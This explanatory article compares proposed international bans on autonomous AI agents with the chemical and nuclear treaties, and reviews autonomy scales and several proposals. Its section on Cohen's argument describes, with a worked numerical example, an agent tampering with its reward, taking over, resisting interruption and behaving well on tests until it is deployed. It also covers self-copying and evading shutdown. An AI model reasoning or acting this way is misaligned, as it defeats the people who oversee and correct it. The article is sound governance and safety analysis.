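# An international ban on highly autonomous AI agents, compared with the chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation treaties

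## AI agents, autonomy and what a ban could forbid

An international ban on highly autonomous AI agents would be a treaty in which states promise not to build or run AI systems that carry out long chains of actions with little or no human control, and not to let their companies and citizens do so. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and software that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet, change it and email it to an accountant, while a chatbot only answers questions about it. Researchers and campaigners who want such a ban often cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as models.

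No such ban is in force, and diplomats are still some way from drafting one. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The summit in Barbados where he spoke did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, according to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Two days earlier, talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, a much narrower class of system, had ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years and no commitment to binding limits (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Outside government, Miotti (2026) went further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calling for a prohibition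 on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work. Many agents already run unsupervised without being nearly that capable.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice on some invoices, and a programmer asks a coding agent to find and fix the bug.

The agent's core is a model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers called weights. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The scaffold, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, turns that text into actions. It sends the model the programmer's request and a list of tools for searching the files, editing a file and running a command. The model's first output might be a request to search the shop's code for the word "tax". The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The next output is a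 request to open two of the files, the one after that is a proposed edit, and the loop continues. The shop's automatic tests might fail after the first edit and pass after the second. The last request is to put the corrected code on the live site.

Permissions determine which of these requests the scaffold carries out immediately and which it holds until someone approves them. They also determine which accounts and passwords the agent can access. Each pass through the loop uses processing time on specialised chips, usually in a data centre far from the programmer.

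The only parts that are hard to obtain are the weights of a leading model and the chips to run it. A competent programmer can write a simple scaffold quickly, and changing a permission may take one click. This matters for a treaty because the features that make a system an agent, and make it autonomous, are mostly in the parts that are easy to make or change.

### Where a person can step in

The programmer can keep control at several points. She can ask for a plan and approve or reject it before any work starts. She can set the scaffold to require her approval for each action, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. The agent may also stop by itself to ask a question or request a password. She can read the finished change before it reaches customers, and she can switch the agent off.

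Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives partial evidence of how people use these chances. It examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose default settings then required a person to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval of all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

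In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic argues that people do this job badly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were working on code that was not their own, so they may have cared less than an owner would. Still, the gap is wide enough to cause problems for any treaty that relies on the words "human approval", because a person who approves everything would meet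 that requirement while a software check that stops far more harm would not.

### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding, approving or being able to intervene. Capability is how hard a task the agent can complete. The two are easy to confuse because advertisers tend to promise both at once.

An agent can be highly capable but have little autonomy, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an agent that scores well on tests of skill but has to consult its user before every action. The opposite case is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. Anthropic found real cases of the second kind. On a ten-point scale, agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, though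 a Claude model assigned those scores and nobody could check most of them by hand.

The essay mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can build an agent from the same model and tools to require human input constantly or never. That seems right as a point about engineering, but in use, autonomy tends to rise with the complexity of the task. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the actions that Anthropic sampled on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests one reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A rule requiring human involvement is therefore most burdensome on complex tasks, where agents are most useful.

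A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, at nearly five hours. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long, though it may finish them much sooner. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes.

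Definitions also differ on who counts as the supervisor. In the Knight essay, the "user" whose involvement lowers an agent's autonomy may be another AI agent. A treaty that borrowed this wording would treat a group of agents supervising one another as under control. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises a different problem because it includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an AI agent. A system that asks permission at every step would not meet that definition, so the treaty would not cover it until someone changed its settings to let it act without asking.

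### Training, inference and weights

A developer produces a model's weights through training, in which the model processes enormous numbers of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens on every pass round the loop in the invoice job and every time a chatbot answers.

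For a treaty, training and inference differ partly in where they happen and how many actors carry them out. Few organisations can afford a leading training run, whereas anyone with access to a model can run inference all day. A model's capability can also grow after training ends, so inspectors could not rely on a single test. Recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra compute, or processing power, at the time of use. With a better scaffold and a larger inference budget, the same weights can do more next year than when they were first tested.

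Who holds the model's weights also matters. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so it can refuse a customer, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. But it still has only a partial view of what customers do. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, and may not know whether a person is reviewing an agent's work at a later stage. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Nobody can recall the model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring.

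### The two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapon for every member state on the same terms. States that held chemical weapons had to destroy them, and each party must also enforce the ban on people and companies within its jurisdiction (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). That organisation, the OPCW, carries out inspections. It has 193 member states, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements.

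The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, divides its members into two groups. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material is not going into bombs. In return, the text, which UNODA publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, promises them access to civil nuclear technology and commits every party to negotiate towards disarmament.

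### Acts a treaty can forbid

The acts a treaty forbids determine who has to change their behaviour. Article I of the chemical treaty, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces under *CWC Treaty*, forbids a long list of acts. The nuclear treaty has a shorter list. These prohibitions would apply to AI agents as follows.

| Act | In the two treaties | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
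| Developing | Chemical: no party may develop or produce the weapons. Nuclear: non-nuclear states may not manufacture them. | Training a model, or writing the scaffold that turns an existing model into an agent |
| Possessing | Chemical: no acquiring, stockpiling or retaining, and a duty to destroy. Nuclear: non-nuclear states may not acquire. | Keeping the weights and scaffold in storage, switched off |
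| Running | No separate rule | Inference in a loop, with tools and permissions |
| Using for a purpose | Chemical: no use, and no military preparations for use. Nuclear: no rule on use. | Setting the agent to a particular task, such as breaking into computer networks |
| Transferring | Chemical: no transfer to anyone. Nuclear: no transfer by nuclear-weapon states to any recipient, and no receipt by the others. | Publishing weights, handing over a copy and possibly selling access |

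The first row involves a hard choice between banning training and banning the writing of scaffolds. The same trained model can serve as a chatbot or an agent, so a ban on training would cover a lot that nobody wants to forbid, while a ban on writing scaffolds would target short programs that are already widespread. Running an agent has no counterpart in the older treaties, because a chemical shell is either in storage or in use. An agent can spend weeks processing harmless invoices, and whether that should count as a breach depends on whether the danger lies in the agent's purpose or in the lack of control over it.

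It is also unclear what would count as transferring an agent. A customer who pays for access can use the agent without receiving its weights, and neither treaty had to deal with weapons that people could rent. Both treaties also forbid helping others do what is banned, though the nuclear treaty does so in narrower terms. A similar rule for agents could cover a company that leases out chips.

### A sample clause

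The clause below is an invention for this reference, a test case that belongs to no state's or campaign's proposal:

> No state may develop or run, or let anyone under its jurisdiction develop or run, an AI agent that acts without human approval and has a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more.

The clause covers developing and running a forbidden agent but not possessing or transferring one, so a state could store such an agent or sell it abroad without breaking the letter of the rule. Its phrase about jurisdiction follows the chemical weapons treaty in reaching private companies through their governments. The ban applies only to agents that meet both a capability condition and an autonomy condition. This excludes an unsupervised calculator, which isn't capable enough, and an expert system that asks before each step, which isn't autonomous enough. The limit applies to the agent rather than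 the job, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon would breach the clause by fixing a five-minute tax fault with its approval prompts turned off. The ban on development is also hard to apply to an agent that "acts without human approval", since the customer often chooses the approval setting after the developer has finished.

The drafters of an actual ban would first have to choose which act to forbid, then define autonomy so that an inspector and a company lawyer would read it the same way, and then set a measurable limit. They could tell which parts of the chemical and nuclear treaties are worth borrowing only after making these decisions. They would then have to decide how to check compliance, how to deal with software being so easily copied, and on what terms states, including those with the most to lose, would join and stay.

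## Choosing what to prohibit

The sample clause forbids agents that are both capable and unsupervised. Other proposals would forbid a particular way of choosing actions, particular behaviour such as self-copying, or any system above a certain level of ability, even if it is supervised. A drafter has to compare the reasons for these proposals as well as their wording, because a ban only makes sense if it covers the systems its supporters fear.

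### Agents that plan over long periods

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, makes the most exact argument for a prohibition. It proposes a ban on building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", with strict controls on the resources for building them. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and ranks them by how well it expects them to serve a given goal over a long period. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, are among the paper's five authors. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in September 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group.

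His central example is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts its behaviour to get more. A manager might, for instance, type in a score every evening for an agent that keeps a shop's accounts. An agent that reasons as well as a person could work out that it would get high scores either by keeping the accounts well or by taking control of the manager's keyboard.

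Cohen assumes that such an agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it gathers information whenever the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The agent also does not rule out in advance that it would benefit from tampering with the source of its reward, and it can experiment with that source at fairly little loss to itself. Finally, Cohen assumes that the agent has some course of action it can expect to end in a successful takeover. If all of this holds, Cohen concludes, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take that course. It would set its own reward to the maximum, and its main remaining incentive would be to keep anyone from interrupting. The chance of an interruption never reaches zero, so the agent could always use more energy to reduce it, and Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

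How far ahead the agent plans affects whether a takeover is worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent can earn at most one point a day, and honest bookkeeping earns it 0.8. If it attempts a takeover, it earns nothing for 50 days. The attempt has a 90% chance of working, after which the agent earns the full point every day. If it fails, someone switches the agent off and it earns nothing more. Over 1,000 days, honest work earns 800 points, while a takeover earns an average of 0.9 × 950, or 855. Over 100 days, honest work earns 80 points and a takeover averages only 45, so an agent that counted only the next 100 days would keep doing honest work. If the chance of success were 70%, a takeover would average only 665 points even over 1,000 days, so the agent would do best to behave well until its chances improved.

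That patience makes testing hard. To learn whether an agent would escape if it could, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, and it might take it. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, describes this dilemma. Testers could instead fake the opportunity by running the agent in a sealed-off imitation of the world and watching what it does. This works only as long as the agent cannot tell the imitation from the real world. Once it can, it has a strong reason to behave well, because passing the test gets it deployed. Cohen expects the method to fail suddenly. Even hundreds of papers showing that it works on current agents would not show that it works on the first agent able to recognise the imitation.

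This is why Cohen and colleagues want to stop developers from building these agents, instead of letting them build first and test afterwards. They also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. Nobody can directly measure whether a system could escape, so Cohen would use proxies: a list of dangerous capabilities, and estimates of the compute and kind of training such an agent would require. He would exempt systems trained with too little compute to be a threat, and pure imitators of human behaviour, which in his view will never act in radically superhuman ways however well they imitate. The ban would loosen as researchers learned to build planning agents safely.

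Under this definition, a planner that needs human approval for every action is still a long-term planning agent, because the definition concerns how the system ranks its plans. That fits the argument, since a system that plans far better than its supervisor could probably get its plans approved. The sample clause exempts any agent that acts with human approval, so it would allow some of the systems that Cohen and colleagues most want to stop.

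"Time horizon" also has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. The "long time horizon" in their definition is the period over which the agent weighs the consequences of a plan. METR's time horizon, which the sample clause uses, is the length of task that a model can complete. An agent could complete ten-hour programming jobs and give no weight to anything that happens after each job ends.

### Would planning agents really behave this way?

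Cohen says that his conclusion is conditional and that he makes no claim about which agents people are likely to build. The assumption about tampering looks the most open to dispute. Cohen accepts that it is much less plausible for human beings. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they asked for, and he says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. Children receive many rewards, and most become adults who care about things other than reward. Training might also produce AI agents that care about other things.

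He answers that reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to make an agent pick the actions that earn the most reward. An agent that considers different possible sources of its reward should also do better in a complicated world, so developers who want performance will tend to build such agents. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about training methods and could be wrong.

How well the argument applies today also depends on how closely current systems resemble the agents it describes. In the 2024 interview, Cohen called language models a hybrid. He said they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and that their strength came from imitating human text. The argument applies more strongly as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

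Cohen has designed an agent to which his own conclusion would not apply. It works in a sealed room with one person, and it gives weight only to the reward it receives before the door opens. Nothing it says can affect the outside world until after that, so it gains nothing by influencing that world. This design limits the agent's commercial use, since it cannot answer email or trade shares from a sealed room, and Cohen admits the arrangement would be inconvenient for some uses. But a treaty's drafters could exempt agents of this kind without weakening his argument.

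Cohen reports that most of his academic critics either decline to discuss speculation or say that they worry more about other AI risks, and he complains that neither group disputes a premise of his argument. He is not a neutral source on his critics. Still, the problem with testing remains even if much of the rest of the argument is doubtful. A government that gave the argument a one in ten chance of being right would have no reliable test to find out, and it might still want the ban if the drawbacks were small enough.

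### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He calls a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI, if it matches or exceeds the most capable people in all three. He wants governments to prevent AGI and the superintelligence he expects would follow.

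Aguirre worries little about systems with only one of the properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model that can discuss anything but not very well, or AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. Systems with two of the properties need more care. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a brilliant general system that only answers questions is passive. Any system without all three properties can count as "Tool AI", provided people can control it to a degree that matches its power. Aguirre does not claim that tools are harmless, and gives the chainsaw as an example of a dangerous one.

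Aguirre's standard for control is that people should stay closely involved in important decisions, and that wherever a system acts by itself, its makers should guarantee limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes mathematical proofs about software will eventually supply such guarantees, but they currently work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

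Aguirre has more reasons for a ban than Cohen does. He fears loss of control, but also mass replacement of workers, the spread of new weapons, war between great powers, and a handful of companies absorbing much of the economy. Many of these dangers would remain even if AGI did exactly what its owners told it to, so proof that an agent was obedient would remove Cohen's main reason for a ban but leave several of Aguirre's.

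Aguirre separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. He would prohibit runaway progress to superintelligence, and he wants that prohibition defined as crisply as possible. He therefore proposes hard caps on compute, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP for the total that goes into any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the speed at which a model runs. No developer had reached the first cap when he wrote. Companies would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is very roughly a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running a model. Aguirre concedes that compute is only a stand-in for capability, and better algorithms could make the caps too loose.

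Aguirre thinks hard lines are more difficult to draw for AGI short of superintelligence, and he would start with liability. Anyone who developed or hosted a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm it did, regardless of fault. The firms involved would share that liability, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had adequate guarantees of safety and control. Judges could order a dangerous project to stop. Licensing would follow, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. Developers of the most capable systems would have to provide quantitative guarantees before they started building. He hopes these terms would persuade companies not to build AGI.

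The sample clause has no condition for generality, so it would prohibit an agent that only lays out the wiring of computer chips, if the agent worked unsupervised on jobs that would take an engineer ten hours. Aguirre would treat that agent as a narrow tool. A generality condition would fix this, but the drafter would then have to define and measure a third property.

### A scientist without goals

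*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio, Cohen and others, proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead of agents. One part of the system would generate theories to explain a set of observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own and would take no actions. Its designers want it to help scientists with research and to act as a guard on other companies' agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm.

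Scientist AI could replace agents in some kinds of work. It could tell a programmer why a shop's software charges tax twice, but she would have to correct the code herself. However, someone could turn it into an agent by writing a scaffold that repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to fix the fault, carries out the answer and reports the result. Aguirre has the same worry about his question-answering tools, since it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. A treaty that allowed Scientist AI would therefore need a rule about what people may connect it to.

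### Red lines on self-copying and loss of control

A "red line" in this debate is a limit that states would agree never to cross. It may apply to what an AI system does or to what people do with one. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026 and to back them with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including a former head of the OPCW. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

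The campaign leaves the wording of red lines to scientists and diplomats and does not endorse any particular one. Its organisers give examples, two of which concern autonomous agents. One would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The other would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of them.

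The first example draws on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading scientists from China and the West. Its signatories want no AI system to be "able to" copy or improve itself without explicit human "approval and assistance", and they count creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability as a form of copying. They also want no AI system to take actions to unduly increase its power and influence. Another red line covers systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines. This concern is similar to Cohen's worry about testing.

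The word "assistance" in the Beijing text is useful because it requires a person to take part. If authorisation were enough, one click could license unlimited copying, and users of Anthropic's coding agent approve the great majority of the prompts they see.

The phrase "able to" is harder for a drafter to use. An agent with permission to run commands on the server that holds its weights can probably copy itself. If the weights are moved to a locked-down server, the same agent, with the same skills, no longer can. A ban on the ability to self-copy is therefore partly a rule about computer security. It would be especially hard to apply to open-weight models, because any agent that can download a file and rent a server has most of what it needs to copy itself.

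These red lines would also leave most autonomous agents legal. An agent could work unsupervised for a month without crossing either of the campaign's two example lines, as long as it could not copy or improve itself and people could always switch it off. That may be part of their appeal, since the organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree.

Experts so far agree more on which areas need red lines than on how to word them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which records discussions at a workshop, lists loss of control and autonomous control of critical infrastructure among seven areas for red lines, but participants did not fully agree on the specific lines. The emphasis of the scientists in the IDAIS dialogues has also shifted. Their June 2026 statement was chiefly about cyberattacks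 and biological misuse, and placed loss of control among the broader challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

The end-2026 deadline will almost certainly pass without the agreement the call asked for. In late November the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to begin discussions. The organisers had also outlined a more modest year-end target of either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. Even if one of these appeared in the last weeks of December, it would only start the drafting.

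### Bans on superintelligence

Other campaigners would leave today's agents alone and prohibit a level of capability that nobody has reached yet. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, argued for this in Persuasion in June 2026. He describes superintelligent systems as vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous, and able to overpower a country's security institutions. He sees no technical way to keep control of them. Even if one laboratory found a way, he adds, nothing would stop another company or country from building them without it. He wants the ban soon because better algorithms and chips may eventually make the necessary equipment too small to monitor.

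The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States in September 2026, contains a ban of this kind. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Neither the House nor the Senate version has become law. In early November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, called on Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda.

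A capability ban is hard to time. If the prohibited system does not exist yet, inspectors have nothing to compare a new one with, and by the time they are sure, someone has built it. Aguirre warns that a developer who has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that others may steal it. To address this, the bill's sponsors would pause the training, modification and fine-tuning of systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. They would also forbid systems that show warning signs, including evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, according to a Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

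The warning signs overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines, so the two approaches are more alike than their slogans. The bill also covers more acts than the sample clause. It would forbid possessing or funding superintelligence as well as developing or deploying it, and the new department would supervise the destruction of any that existed, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

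The first half of the bill's definition, at least as The Standard reports it, doesn't require autonomy. A system that outperformed people in most fields would be illegal even if it only answered questions. The bill would therefore ban a sufficiently good Scientist AI, Bengio's substitute for dangerous agents, even though the bill and Scientist AI are meant to prevent the same catastrophe.

### What a ban would cost

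The simplest objection to a ban is that autonomous agents are useful, especially for long and complicated jobs. Cohen acknowledges that a ban on long-term planning agents will prohibit some that would never have caused trouble, and says that only better research into which agents are dangerous can reduce the number of harmless ones banned. He is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary and does not think governments can wait for one.

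Aguirre replies that people can have almost everything they want from AI without AGI. He expects AI tools to transform medicine and speed up science, and he suggests building powerful systems out of several components whose workings people can follow. Nobody has tested the claim at the scale he has in mind. It seems strongest for research, where a few experts can check a result that took a machine a month to produce, and weaker for tasks such as defending a computer network at night, when waiting for a person to approve a step may let an attack succeed.

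Part of this dispute is about what counts as a benefit. Aguirre thinks the main reward the companies seek is a share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year, which they would win by automating human labour. An investor would see this as the benefit a ban would destroy, while Aguirre sees it as one of the reasons for a ban.

Critics of the American bill also warn that slowing down would make the country less competitive. That is a fair objection to one country acting alone. A treaty is meant to address it by binding competitors too, but whether it could depends on which countries join.

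How disruptive a ban would be depends heavily on its wording. A ban on superintelligence would not remove anything people use today, although the American bill's pause would delay new models. The sample clause would restrict ordinary office work as soon as agents passed the eight-hour threshold.

### A ban, a licence or liability

Someone who accepts all of these worries might still prefer regulation to a ban. In *Position* (2025), Osogami proposes that governments regulate agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. The International Dialogues took a similar approach after Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says that developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. A developer who could show this would be free to proceed.

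Cohen objects to licensing because of the testing problem. If no valid safety test exists for a capable planning agent, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, so strict licensing would amount to a ban until the science improved. Looser licensing would approve agents based on tests that the agents had recognised as tests.

The difference is larger between states. Under a licensing treaty, each country's regulator would judge the evidence from its own companies, and other countries would have to trust that judgement. Under a ban, they would only have to check whether the agent exists. But a ban is harder to adapt when the science changes, because states might have to renegotiate the treaty before anyone could build an agent that researchers had shown to be safe. A ban with a built-in procedure for granting exemptions would avoid the worst problems of both approaches, provided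 that no government could grant exemptions on its own.

Aguirre points out that developers are already liable for damage, so legislators could quickly clarify the rules for the riskiest systems without waiting for detailed safety standards. But he does not think liability is enough, because lawsuits take years and may end in fines that barely affect a large company. So he wants personal liability for executives and, later, full regulation. Liability also depends on someone being left to sue, which makes it a poor remedy if an agent permanently escapes human control. It would also do little to restrain a government that used such agents in its military.

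In Aguirre's scheme, prohibitions mostly have to be international, because a company can get round a national ban by moving. Individual countries can handle much of the licensing and liability. The treaty can then be short, with a few clear prohibitions and a duty on each party to regulate whatever falls just below them.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Where the line falls | What it would forbid or restrict | Main reason | What stays legal |
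|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Capable agents that choose plans for their long-term results | Building them; reporting duties and controls on resources | They have reason to escape control, and tests may not reveal it | Weaker systems and pure imitators of people |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Exceeding compute caps; strict liability and licensing near the line | Loss of control, concentrated power, job loss, weapons and war | Tool AI |
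| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (examples only) | Unauthorised self-replication or self-improvement; systems that people cannot shut down | Developing, and for self-replication also deploying | Severe, possibly irreversible harm | Agents that people can stop and that cannot copy or improve themselves |
| IDAIS, Beijing | Copying or improving itself without human approval and assistance; seeking power | Being able to do the first; doing the second | Catastrophe through misuse or loss of control | Systems whose developers can show that they will stay within the lines |
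| Miotti in Persuasion | Superintelligence | Developing it | Nobody knows how to control it | Today's agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and its warning signs | Developing, deploying, possessing or funding it; a pause above 10²⁵ operations | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Systems below the thresholds, and larger ones that the new department approves |
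| Sample clause | Eight-hour time horizon without human approval | Developing or running | None stated | Any agent that asks for approval, and weaker agents that do not |

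## Defining levels of autonomy

The sample clause exempts any agent that acts with human approval, so a drafter has to define acting without approval. Researchers have published several scales of autonomy, but each measures something different. One ranks agents by the user's role, another by what the software may decide, and a third by how many steps the agent takes alone. The same agent can therefore rank high on one scale and low on another.

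### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role their design leaves to the user. In the earlier example of the online shop's sales tax fault, the programmer using a level 1 agent is an operator. She looks for the fault herself, and the agent suggests a search or completes a line of code when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work and asks her for advice, and she can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that requires her consent. At level 5 she is an observer who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

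The word "approver" could mislead a drafter because it suggests close supervision but belongs to level 4, the second-highest level of autonomy. The phrase "with human approval" applies both to a level 4 agent and to one that must ask before every action.

The essay also proposes autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give that body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. The idea is useful for a treaty because each certificate covers a particular set-up rather than a model.

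The proposed test is less convincing because it partly measures skill, which the essay otherwise separates from autonomy. Testers would run the agent on a set of tasks without help and rate it level 5 if it reached a target success rate. If it failed, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed. An unskilled agent would need a lot of help and would get a low rating, even if its owner planned to run it unsupervised.

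### What the system may decide

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course; the program just prints the model's output | A person |
| Router | Which prepared path the program follows | A person decides how each function works, and the system decides when to use it |
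| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | A person decides what the program does, and the system decides how |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next | A person decides which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

To support their position, they collected descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, listed values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy affects each one. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more, but so do many risks. A model at the tool-call level may pick the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, a mistake carries over into later steps, and in a fully autonomous one, the result may have nothing to do with what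 the person wanted. They worry most about safety, because a system that can write and run any code could override human control. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

The paper ranks the risks by reasoning and doesn't count how often agents at each level cause harm. It also gives two definitions of a fully autonomous agent, the top level. The table requires only that the agent create and run new code, while the text adds that it does so "beyond predefined constraints". Almost every coding agent meets the table's definition, but one that runs only inside a locked-down test environment may not meet the text's. A treaty that used the table's definition would ban much of the software industry's daily work.

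In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues use a scale that Bernard Zeigler published in 1990. A level 1 system achieves the objectives people give it, a level 2 system also adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops objectives of its own. The researchers oppose level 3 systems that lack "responsible human oversight". An inspector would struggle to identify level 3 systems, because nobody can determine an agent's objectives from its settings. The researchers also argue that level 2 autonomous weapons would be an existential threat without such oversight, so even on their account a system can be extremely dangerous without developing its own objectives.

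### How long an agent acts alone

A cap on the number of actions an agent may take in a row would avoid some of these arguments about roles and goals. Osogami (2025) proposes such a cap in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* because he thinks training compute, the usual measure, does not reflect what makes agents dangerous.

Training compute is popular with regulators partly because it is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters, or weights, in the model by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the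 abilities of ordinary language models fairly well. It is a much poorer guide to the abilities of agents that gain their skill by searching and planning while they run. Two agents built on the same weights have the same training compute, even if one computes for a second before each action and the other for an hour.

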